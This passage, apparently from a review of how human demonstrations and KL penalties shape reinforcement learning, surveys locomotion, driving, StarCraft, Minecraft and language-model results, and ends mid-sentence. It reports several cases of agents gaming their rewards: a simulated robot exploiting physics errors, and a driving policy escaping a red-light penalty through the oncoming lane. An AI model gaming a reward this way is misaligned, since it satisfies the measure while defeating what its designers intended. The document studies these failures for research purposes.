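In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to cross courses with gaps, hurdles and walls. Its reward depended mainly on forward speed, with smaller terms for using little force, keeping to the middle of the track and not falling. The humanoid learned to jump gaps and steer around walls, although the reward had no term for either. It also developed gaits that Heess and colleagues call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory".

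The reward explains much of this. The humanoid has 28 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and many combinations produce the same forward speed. A runner that swings both arms would earn nearly the same reward as one that holds an arm overhead, so which gait the humanoid learns can depend on chance early in training.

Training runs with identical settings produced very different gaits. Some scored lower, which suggests that the humanoid had got stuck with a mediocre gait. Others differed but scored the same. Their only flaw is that they aren't humanlike, which doesn't matter if the designer just wants the humanoid to cross the course.

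*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a clearer case of an exploit. A simulated four-legged robot, rewarded only for moving at a commanded speed, learned to shake its feet violently against the ground. It stayed within 5% of each commanded speed, so it scored very well, but the gait relied on errors in the simulated physics. The researchers did not run it on the real robot because it could have caused damage.

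Varying the physics during training can expose such tricks without any recordings. If friction changes from one episode to the next, a bounding stride that needs too much grip will often fail, while a new stride that doesn't need it will survive. In some of Heess and colleagues' tests, simpler bodies trained on hurdles coped better with unfamiliar friction and slopes than bodies trained on flat ground. But this method catches only tricks that depend on properties the designers think to vary. Escontrela and colleagues varied friction and body weight in training, apparently for every policy, and the vibrating gait still emerged.

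### Tracking a recorded motion

The most direct way to encourage natural movement is to reward a character for matching a recording pose by pose. DeepMimic (Xue Bin Peng and colleagues, 2018) gives the policy a clock that shows how far through the recording it should be. The reward falls as the character's pose moves away from the recorded pose for that moment.

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared this tracking method with a newer one that it introduced. Tracking usually copied the recorded movements more accurately. In a cartwheel, for example, the joints were on average 3.9 cm from their recorded positions with tracking and 6.7 cm with the newer method.

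A character trained to copy a motion clip accurately can do little else. To walk up to a target and punch it, the character needs another program to choose which clip to follow at each moment. Departing from the clip also lowers the reward, even when the change is useful, such as a longer step to avoid a hole.

### Rewarding any movement that resembles the recordings

The newer method, adversarial motion priors (AMP), does not compare the character with a particular clip. Instead, it trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell recorded movements from the character's own. The character earns a style reward when the discriminator mistakes its movement for a recorded one. Training adds this to the task reward:

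$$r=w_G\,r_G+w_S\,r_S,\qquad r_S=\max\left[0,\ 1-\tfrac{1}{4}(D-1)^2\right]$$

Here $r_G$ is the task reward, $r_S$ is the style reward, and the weights $w_G$ and $w_S$ are both 0.5 in Peng and colleagues' main experiments. Training pushes the discriminator's output, $D$, towards 1 for recorded movements and −1 for the character's. A discriminator that cannot distinguish them outputs 0, which gives a style reward of 0.75.

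Suppose the running figure has a target speed of 3 metres per second. Thirty times a second, the policy receives the position and motion of every limb, along with the target speed, and chooses an angle for each joint. Controllers turn these angles into forces, and the simulator calculates the next pose. If the figure moves at nearly the right speed but waves one arm, the task reward might be 0.9. The discriminator then scores the poses before and after the step, without access to the target speed. If the score is −0.2, the style reward is 0.64 and the total reward is 0.77.

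After many such steps, the program updates both networks. The discriminator trains on pairs of consecutive poses, half from the recordings and half from the figure's present and past attempts. The policy trains on the combined rewards. As the discriminator gets better at detecting the waving arm, the waving lowers the reward more, so the policy has to produce running that is harder to tell from the recordings.

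Like the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, the style reward compares the states an agent reaches instead of its individual actions. Peng and colleagues note that this kind of training also minimises a χ² divergence. But the style reward cannot fall below zero, so when the task and style rewards have equal weights, an agent loses at most 0.5 per step for unnatural movement. If the task reward were raw forward speed, which has no upper limit, a fast enough exploit would outweigh that loss. Peng and colleagues rewarded the figure for matching a target speed, which gives it no reason to go faster.

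The style reward is also a proxy that an agent can exploit. When Peng and colleagues used it alone to teach a front flip, the character tended to shuffle forwards to avoid falling. In another test, they removed joint velocities from the discriminator's inputs, and a character that should have learned to roll held a fixed pose on the ground.

### A dog's gait instead of 13 hand-written terms

Engineers often prevent violent gaits by writing many small penalties and rewards. Escontrela and colleagues replaced 13 such terms from a published reward, such as those for torque, sudden changes of action and collisions, with a motion prior. Their data was 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, adapted to the robot's proportions.

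The table compares the resulting policies in simulation. Cost of transport is the mechanical power a robot uses, divided by its weight and speed, so lower is better.

| Measure | Style reward | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed achieved | Dog recordings | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed achieved | 13 written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed achieved | None | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
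| Cost of transport | Dog recordings | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport | 13 written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport | None | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The policy trained on recordings used 21% to 32% less energy than the one trained with the written reward terms. The policy with no style reward followed the commanded speeds most closely overall, but used 5 to 13 times as much energy as the policy trained on recordings. Training on recordings therefore made the policy slightly less accurate on the rewarded task but greatly reduced its energy use, which the task reward left out.

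The policy trained on recordings also worked on the real robot, which paced at 1 metre per second and switched to a canter at 2. Escontrela and colleagues attribute its efficiency to the dog's gaits, which evolved over millions of years. The method does not optimise for efficiency, so recordings of a limping dog would presumably have produced a limping robot.

### What the recordings leave out

A motion prior can suppress even ordinary human abilities if the recordings do not include them. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to move at speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. With recordings of walking, jogging and running, it earned 90% of the maximum task reward. With only walking recordings, it earned 46% because it never ran and could not reach the higher speeds. With only running recordings, it earned 63% because it could not slow down enough.

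More recordings do not fully solve this. Peng and colleagues warn that a policy trained on a large, varied collection may copy only a few of the movements and ignore others that would suit the task better.

The prior still let characters combine familiar movements in new ways. One humanoid learned from separate clips of walking and punching to walk to a target and punch it. Another had clips of people getting up from the ground. When it fell forwards, it tucked into a roll to get up sooner, although no clip showed this.

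Peng and colleagues also trained characters without any recordings. These characters moved much less naturally than those trained with AMP, but the AMP characters did about as well on the tasks compared. This is evidence that imitating human movement doesn't reduce ability in general, though people can already do most of what those tasks required. Testing whether imitation keeps characters from discovering better movements would require a task where the best movement is one that no person makes.

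The bounding stride shows how large the loss could be. Suppose the discriminator always classifies it as unrecorded and outputs −1, which gives a style reward of 0, while an ordinary sprint passes for a recording and gets 0.75. With equal weights, bounding must raise the task reward by more than 0.75 to be worthwhile. Escontrela and colleagues gave style a weight of 0.65 and the task 0.35, which would raise that threshold to about 1.4. If the task reward also ran from 0 to 1, the figure would never adopt the stride, however fast it was.

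Imitation is also harder when the agent's body is unlike a human's. Nobody can record a *Tyrannosaurus*, but Peng and colleagues trained a simulated one from 10.5 seconds of reference motion, and their method accepts artists' animations as well as recordings. Even a humanoid robot may lack the joints or strength to reproduce an actor's movements exactly. It may also be able to move in ways the actor can't, such as turning its waist all the way round, and a prior built from human recordings would discourage those movements.

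### Driving with half an hour of human data

Cars need to move in physically possible ways and also follow the conventions of other drivers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, gave simulated cars a reward of 1 for reaching a destination within eight seconds and nothing otherwise. A car that hit something or left the road dropped out of the scene. The agents learned by self-play with a small penalty on KL(reference policy‖trained policy), where the reference policy was cloned from 30 minutes of human driving.

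The table gives results for 10,000 scenes that the agents had not seen in training. The other cars were either copies of the agent or replays of recorded drivers, which cannot react.

| Agent | Other cars | Reached goal | Left road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clone | Copies | 49.2% | 15.5% | 14.1% |
| Self-play, no anchor | Copies | 85.7% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Self-play with anchor | Copies | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
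| Human clone | Replays | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no anchor | Replays | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | Replays | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The two self-play agents reached their goals about equally often when driving among copies of themselves, but among replayed recordings of human drivers, the agent without an anchor collided almost twice as often as the anchored one. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and concluded that the anchored agent kept more distance and drove more like the recorded drivers, which helped it anticipate them.

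The anchored agent also drove more like a human. In the training scenes, its average displacement from the recorded drivers' positions was 0.54, compared with 1.32 without the anchor and 0.31 for the clone. However, the share of goals reached fell by about one percentage point.

### Driving without human recordings

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach at a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They used their simulator, Gigaflow, to train one policy on 1.6 billion km of self-play without any recorded driving. They still built a good deal of human knowledge into the reward, which favours reaching destinations and staying centred in a lane, and penalises collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The weights on these terms vary from car to car, so the policy learned to share the road with both cautious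 and reckless drivers.

On Waymax, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes (0.42%). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. On nuPlan, another benchmark based on recorded traffic, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and they judged none to be its fault. It completed 97% to 99% of its routes on three benchmarks in the CARLA simulator. Its realism score, which measures how well simulated traffic reproduces recorded behaviour, was 0.62.

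The 0.42% and the anchored agent's 14.7% are not directly comparable, so they do not show that human data makes driving worse. The other cars in Waymax follow recorded paths but can brake, whereas Cornelisse and Vinitsky's replayed drivers could not. Gigaflow's policy trained on over a trillion steps and their agent on about 140 million. One goal measure is reaching a point in eight seconds, and the other is completing a route of a kilometre or more. A realism score also cannot be converted into a distance from recorded positions.

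Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that their policy drove an average of 17.5 years between incidents in simulation. All the other road users in that test ran the same policy with settings that favoured safety, so the test could not reveal conventions that would confuse people. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns of the same problem in other driving simulators that rely on self-play. The pedestrians may also have been unrealistic, because everyone in Gigaflow moves by the same vehicle equations, according to *SHRED* (2026). SHRED trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians without human recordings but gives each type its own way of moving.

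Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and found that much depends on the details. Their early agents took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. A later policy learned to avoid the red-light penalty by entering junctions through the oncoming lane, which the line that triggered the penalty did not cover. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although its red-light reward seems to have been very similar.

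Other problems were closer to conventions that only the cars shared. In 63 tests where a car on a side road met one on the main road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the markings that require side-road traffic to yield changed the outcome only once. The cars had evidently learned to avoid each other without using the rule that a human driver would expect them to follow. Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to calculate whether a car had yielded, so they could not simply reward yielding. They suggest using human data instead.

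Their Waymax results also show safety and human-likeness improving together without an anchor:

| Policy | Collisions | Average distance from recorded positions |
|---|---|---|
| Sisask's simpler network | 4.32% | 11.38 m |
| Sisask's transformer | 2.20% | 8.34 m |
| Gigaflow | 0.43% | 5.87 m |

Three policies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern resembles the one in chess, where stronger versions of Leela predicted human moves better. Roads and other traffic limit where a competent driver can go, so good drivers will often end up in similar places.

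### The same test with and without an anchor

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* isolates the anchor's effect better than either earlier study. Every self-play agent trained for 20 billion steps with the same reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The table compares agents trained without an anchor to agents whose anchor was cloned from 30 minutes of human driving.

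| Measure | No anchor | With anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions among copies | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| At-fault collisions among replayed drivers | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road among replayed drivers | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Trips without any failure among replayed drivers | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The anchor made at-fault collisions much rarer but did not change the overall success rate, partly because the anchored agent left the road more often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found the same side effect in 2024. They inferred each driver's steering and acceleration from imperfect position data, and replaying those inferred actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. An agent anchored to such data can learn to ignore many of the data's errors but seems to keep some.

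Crashes also became less severe. The share of at-fault collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% without an anchor to 2.0% with one. Using more than 30 minutes of human data brought little further improvement, and ten minutes was not enough to match these results. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger model of human driving as its anchor, but the results with the 30-minute clone show that a designer may not need such a large model.

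The anchored agents took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a trip, compared with 3.8 for the agents without an anchor. The unanchored agents drove very fast and squeezed through narrow gaps because training gives less weight to later rewards. Driving this way is an exploit on a public road, but it might be a useful skill on a racetrack, and anchoring agents to ordinary commuters would suppress it.

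## Human demonstrations as a guide to exploration

The argument for a tradeoff assumes that an agent trained without a human prior would eventually find the strategies that the prior suppresses. But where reward is rare, as in NetHack, such an agent may find nothing, and a human prior could lead to more discoveries.

### Twenty correct choices in a row

Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from 10 possible actions, and gives a reward only at the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. At a million attempts a second, its first success would take about three million years. If a human prior gives each correct choice a probability of 0.5, the agent succeeds once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about one in a million. Its first success would then take about a second.

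The prior can help even if people rarely take some of the steps. Suppose they make one of the correct choices only one time in 1,000, and each of the others half the time. The agent then succeeds about once in 520 million attempts, which is still feasible in a fast simulator. Each unusual step is 100 times less likely than under random choice, but each familiar step is five times more likely, so the prior beats random choice when up to five of the 20 steps are unusual. With six or more, random choice does better, but neither agent would find the solution in practice.

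Human examples are much less necessary when a designer can reward each step. If every correct choice earned a reward, a random agent would need about ten attempts to find the first, ten more to find the second, and about 200 in total.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time, with much of the map hidden. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the program has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A game takes thousands of steps, and the main reward depends only on the result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

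Random variation is a poor way to find new strategies in such a game. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft that it can't use well. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to build and control them skilfully over thousands of steps before it received any reward for doing so.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept it near the policy it had learned by imitation. The researchers also sampled strategies from human games, such as the order in which a player made the first 20 buildings and units, and sometimes rewarded the agent for following them. AlphaStar trained in a league against earlier versions of itself and agents trained to find its weaknesses.

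The table gives the ratings from their test of each use of human data.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| As above, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| As above, with human strategies too | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human games had a lower rating than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which was rated 418. Reinforcement learning without a penalty for departing from human play raised the rating only 84 points above imitation alone, and adding the penalty raised it another 380. Staying near human play during training made this agent much stronger, the opposite of what a tradeoff would suggest.

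The test used only one map, one of the game's three races and shorter training. The opponents had also started from human games, and some had trained to follow particular human strategies. An agent with its own style might have done badly against them for the same reason that DORA did badly among human-like Diplomacy players. But an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain a rating below "Very Easy". The researchers did not test a penalty that weakened over time, which might have improved AlphaStar further.

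The full version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, while the version trained only by imitation ranked above 84%. The full version's best rating was 6,275, slightly below the 6,334 that Vinyals and colleagues calculated for Dario Wünsch, a professional player on their team. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence about reaching expert level, but not about going far beyond it.

AlphaStar did produce strategies that surprised professionals. DeepMind's first *AlphaStar* post (January 2019) describes agents that built more workers than usual to strengthen their economy, or sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers. Wünsch said that an early version used strategies he hadn't thought of before. Grzegorz Komincz, who lost to it 5–0, described its "very human style of gameplay". Both descriptions can be true because an agent can combine familiar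 actions into a new plan.

In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019), the professional player Diego Schwimer calls AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual". According to the post, a system without prior knowledge would have had "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies. All three players quoted there advised the project or played in its test matches, and nobody counted how many of the strategies were new.

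The human prior may also have prevented an exploit. AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, which is harder for a person. Vinyals and colleagues say the agent did not seem to exploit this advantage, and they credit the human prior.

### Learning Minecraft from videos

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft tools, and each tool gives access to better materials. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gave an agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes. The agent saw the screen and used a mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times a second. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, which an agent that attacked at random half the time would manage about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

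Thousands of hours of Minecraft videos are available online, but they do not show which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play and recorded their actions. They then trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and it identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network by behavioural cloning to predict each action from earlier frames alone.

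Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agent for each item on the way to the pickaxe. Some versions had extra behavioural cloning on videos of the early game.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Clone of all the videos | Yes | Mined iron ore and made furnaces |
| Clone with extra early-game training | No | Stopped at crafting tables |
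| Clone with extra early-game training | Yes | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The last agent also collected diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for people given the same goal. People made the pickaxe more often, in 12% of episodes.

Baker and colleagues think the agent without a penalty forgot skills before it needed them. The clone was trained on demonstrations of people smelting iron, for example, but an agent must first collect wood and stone. Training that improved the agent's wood-chopping could erase what the network had learned about the later steps, because those steps had not yet earned any reward. The penalty preserves those skills until the agent needs them.

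Keeping an agent close to a clone of human behaviour can only preserve skills that the clone has. The clone trained on all the videos never learned to smelt iron, probably because it was too unlikely to try even when it had the materials.

An agent rewarded for each item still needs guidance, because the quickest way to earn one reward can make the next harder to reach. After making a wooden pickaxe, an agent gets stone fastest by digging straight down. But this leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe, which a good player would take along.

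These results come from single training runs, and the run without a penalty used a lower learning rate, the best of five that the researchers tried. They are still strong evidence that human data can determine whether an agent learns a great deal or almost nothing. The experiment shows that a human prior can help an agent reach a distant reward, but because people already knew how to make a diamond pickaxe, it doesn't show that the agent will then find something people have missed.

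### Diamonds without human data

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human data or a planned sequence of easier tasks. As DreamerV3 plays, it trains a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. It then practises on short sequences that the model generates, while another network estimates the rewards that would follow. This gives it much more practice than its games alone.

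*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that all ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Three other algorithms that learned from scratch found none. By the end of training, DreamerV3 collected diamonds in 0.4% of episodes.

Its task was considerably easier than VPT's in some respects:

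| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Diamond pickaxe, which needs three diamonds | One diamond |
| Crafting | Mouse movements in the game's menus | Ready-made crafting actions |
| Breaking blocks | Agent must keep attacking | Simplified |
| Input | Screen image | Screen image, item counts, health and hunger |
| Episode length | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Reward | For items, with more for later ones | 1 for each of 12 milestones |
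| Training | 16.8 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Episodes with diamonds | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

The difference in controls matters most when comparing the two. VPT's random agent failed to collect its first log, and DreamerV3 did not face that problem in the same form. DreamerV3's success therefore shows that diamonds do not always require human examples and that a better learning algorithm can replace some of the guidance they provide, but not that an agent could learn VPT's task from scratch. DreamerV3 trained for nine days on one graphics processor, while pretraining VPT's largest clone took about nine days on 720.

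DreamerV3 still received human help through its reward, which was based on 12 milestones leading towards the goal, from a log to a diamond. As in the task with 20 choices, these milestones replace one extremely unlikely success with a series of easier ones. Training DreamerV3 with VPT's controls would show more clearly how much of the difference comes from the algorithm.

### When the clone is too confident

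A human prior guides exploration badly if it is overconfident in situations that nobody demonstrated. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, discussed earlier for its test of artificially narrow reference policies, also shows that behavioural cloning can produce such narrow, overconfident policies on its own.

Training fits the clone's bell curves to the demonstrations but does not directly constrain them elsewhere. Their spread away from the demonstrations shrank towards zero as training continued, so the clone's predictions were most certain in situations unlike those in the demonstrations.

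An agent that explores such a situation gets a very large penalty for departing from what may be a bad guess, and the penalty can easily outweigh the reward.

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters here too. Suppose the trained policy has a spread of 5, and its centre is 5 units from that of a reference policy with a spread of 0.5. KL(trained policy‖reference policy), which the paper studies, is then about 97 nats, but KL(reference policy‖trained policy) is only 2.3. VPT used the second direction, which is less prone to such large values but still encourages the agent to copy the reference policy's confident mistakes.

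Setting a minimum spread for the clone's predictions limits how much the penalty explodes, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards the clone's bad guesses in unfamiliar situations, where it should weaken. Combining several separately trained clones did not fully prevent the spread from collapsing.

The paper's remedy is to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its predictions on similarity to recorded examples. The spread of its predictions is small near the demonstrations and large far from them. In one test, a simulated hand had to open a door and earned reward only for succeeding. With 25 demonstrations, the agent reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, a quarter as many as the previous leading method needed.

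To isolate the effect of the spread, a further test gave every reference policy the same centres. Acting on the centres alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Agents trained with spreads from neural networks reached at most 20% and then got worse, while those trained with the Gaussian process's spread reached nearly 100%. The Gaussian process required a modest amount of extra computation for small datasets, but with 15,000 recorded actions each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

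This remedy conflicts with the pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed, which becomes more restrictive when its models of a person make conflicting predictions. Loosening the constraint to act like a human in unfamiliar situations helps an agent explore, but a flawed reward is also most likely to be wrong there. The door task had a reliable reward, so the agent could explore freely without learning an exploit.

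An overconfident clone can hinder exploration even without a penalty. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that in some tasks, a clone may never take a good action that the demonstrator sometimes takes, because the recorded sample happens not to include it. Reinforcement learning that relies on the clone's attempts then cannot learn that the action is good.

### Starting priors and binding priors

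A starting prior determines only where reinforcement learning begins, as human games did for AlphaGo Master. It doesn't change which policy is best, although the agent may never find that policy. A binding prior penalises departures from it throughout training, and so changes which policy is best. Pretrained language models can serve as either kind of prior (see "Whether pretraining on human text limits what reinforcement learning can find").

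A prior that makes an agent's first success possible can also stop the agent from repeating it, so a designer might want to weaken the prior. In the task with 20 choices, suppose success is worth 1 and the penalty is β times KL(trained policy‖reference policy). At β = 0.1, the best policy succeeds only 2% of the time, because always succeeding would require a KL divergence of 13.9 nats. At β = 0.05, it succeeds 99.8% of the time.

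Baker and colleagues found that a large penalty prevented their Minecraft agent from improving its reward, while a small one failed to protect its skills. They therefore started with a weight of 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training. They wanted the agent to be free eventually to maximise its reward, however far that took it from human behaviour, but when training stopped after about 4,000 rounds, the weight was still about 0.027, or 14% of its starting value. The schedule depended only on the number of rounds, so the penalty weakened whether or not the agent had reached the later items.

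A fixed penalty can still leave room for improvement. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play without letting it play the game. The agent practised inside a world model learned from the recordings, with a constant penalty on KL(trained policy‖reference policy). The reference was the agent's own policy after behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning improved on behaviour cloning, especially for the harder items, and the agent collected diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes.

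The penalty for departing from human behaviour is worth keeping in Dreamer 4 because the agent cannot test unusual behaviour in the real game, and its world model may be wrong about situations that the recordings do not cover. When an agent has an accurate reward and simulator, developers can safely phase out the penalty once the agent no longer needs help finding rewards. If either is flawed, phasing out the penalty may only delay the exploits.

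## Whether pretraining on human text limits what reinforcement learning can find

A language model first learns to predict the next token in mostly human text, which is behavioural cloning of the people who wrote it. Reinforcement learning then starts from this pretrained model, and some developers add a KL penalty to keep the model close to it. Without the penalty, training still starts from a model of mostly human text. Either the starting point or the penalty could keep the model from finding a solution that nobody has written down.

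Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a simple program can check the answer. Developers then don't need a learned reward model, so the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured is much less of a worry.

### Why some recipes dropped the penalty

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, the checker gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and training compares each reward with the rest of the group:

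$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one answer in eight is correct, its score $A_i$ is 2.6 and each wrong answer scores −0.38. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

The original GRPO includes a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and several universities, removes it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. Its model averaged 50% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 30% for its plain GRPO run. But the paper's breakdown of this gain by change leaves out the removal of the penalty, so the score is little evidence of whether removing it helped.

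GRPO also stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen by a factor of 1.2 in one round of training, a limit that DAPO raised to 1.28. If the limit held exactly, a one-in-a-million token would need 72 rounds to reach a probability of 50% under the old factor and 54 under the new one. This limit only slows learning, whereas a fixed KL penalty also changes which policy is best.

Later recipes differ on the penalty. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept one with β = 0.0001, arguing that the case for removing it applies mostly to models with no earlier training in reasoning. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without a penalty and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Two 2026 studies described below used 0.04 and 0.05.

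These values have very different effects. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β multiplies the total divergence. Always giving that answer is worth the penalty only if the reference policy would give it at least once in $e^{1/\beta}$ attempts. At β = 0.05, that is once in about 485 million attempts. At β = 0.0001, it is once in $e^{10{,}000}$, which excludes almost nothing. NVIDIA's penalty could therefore steady training without much affecting which answers the model can eventually favour.

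### More reliable on fewer problems

To find out whether training gives a model new abilities, researchers often use a measure called pass@k. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the average chance of at least one success falls from 96% to 51%.

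One success in hundreds of attempts is a suitable standard for discovery, because a model has to find a correct proof only once if a program can recognise it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

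The result does not seem to be due to lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that the starting model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ways to reason. The size of the network was not the obstacle, because a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its starting model at every tested value of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

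A KL penalty cannot be the whole explanation either, because Yue and colleagues found similar limits in training runs without one. When they added a penalty with β = 0.001, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 fell sharply. This is surprising, because the best policy under the penalty keeps equally good answers in their original proportions. But a real training run may stop far from that policy.

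### The "invisible leash"

One proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning only changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give. Taken strictly, this would not rule out any answer, because language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, accept this point and measure what a model can find in a realistic number of attempts. In one comparison, they tested a model from ProRL, NVIDIA's long-training project, against the model it was trained from, giving each at least 1,024 attempts per question on 3,404 questions.

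| | ProRL model succeeded | ProRL model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model succeeded | 2,388 | 175 |
| Starting model failed | 48 | 793 |

After training, the model failed 175 questions that it had solved before and solved 48 that it had failed. Losses outnumbered gains partly because the starting model had already solved three-quarters of the questions, which left fewer to gain. The rates were closer, since the model gained 5.7% of the questions it had failed and lost 6.8% of those it had solved. Some of the changes must also be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average will fail all 1,024 attempts 37% of the time. But chance alone would not make losses more common than gains, and every model in the study lost more questions than it gained.

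On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL made the model much more reliable, raising single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, although the starting and trained models both solved every problem when they had 2,048 attempts. In a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it raised single-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained model only 30%.

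Wu and colleagues also trained one model in two ways on the same set of mathematics questions. With 256 attempts per problem, the version given supervised training, which copies worked solutions, solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six benchmarks. The version trained by reinforcement learning with DAPO solved fewer on four of the six.

ProRL's starting model is an awkward test of whether human text sets a limit, because it had already learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The ProRL model's limits were therefore not simply the limits of what people had written.

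### Long training with a moving reference

*Scaling Up RL* describes how NVIDIA tried to keep such a model improving. Training used about 136,000 problems in five areas and about 16,000 GPU hours. NVIDIA found that the KL penalty could dominate training as the model moved away from its reference, so it periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 in logic puzzles.

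Each replacement weakens the tie to the original model. If every round of training reached its optimum, each would multiply the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), apart from the normalising constant. After $i$ rounds, the policy would be

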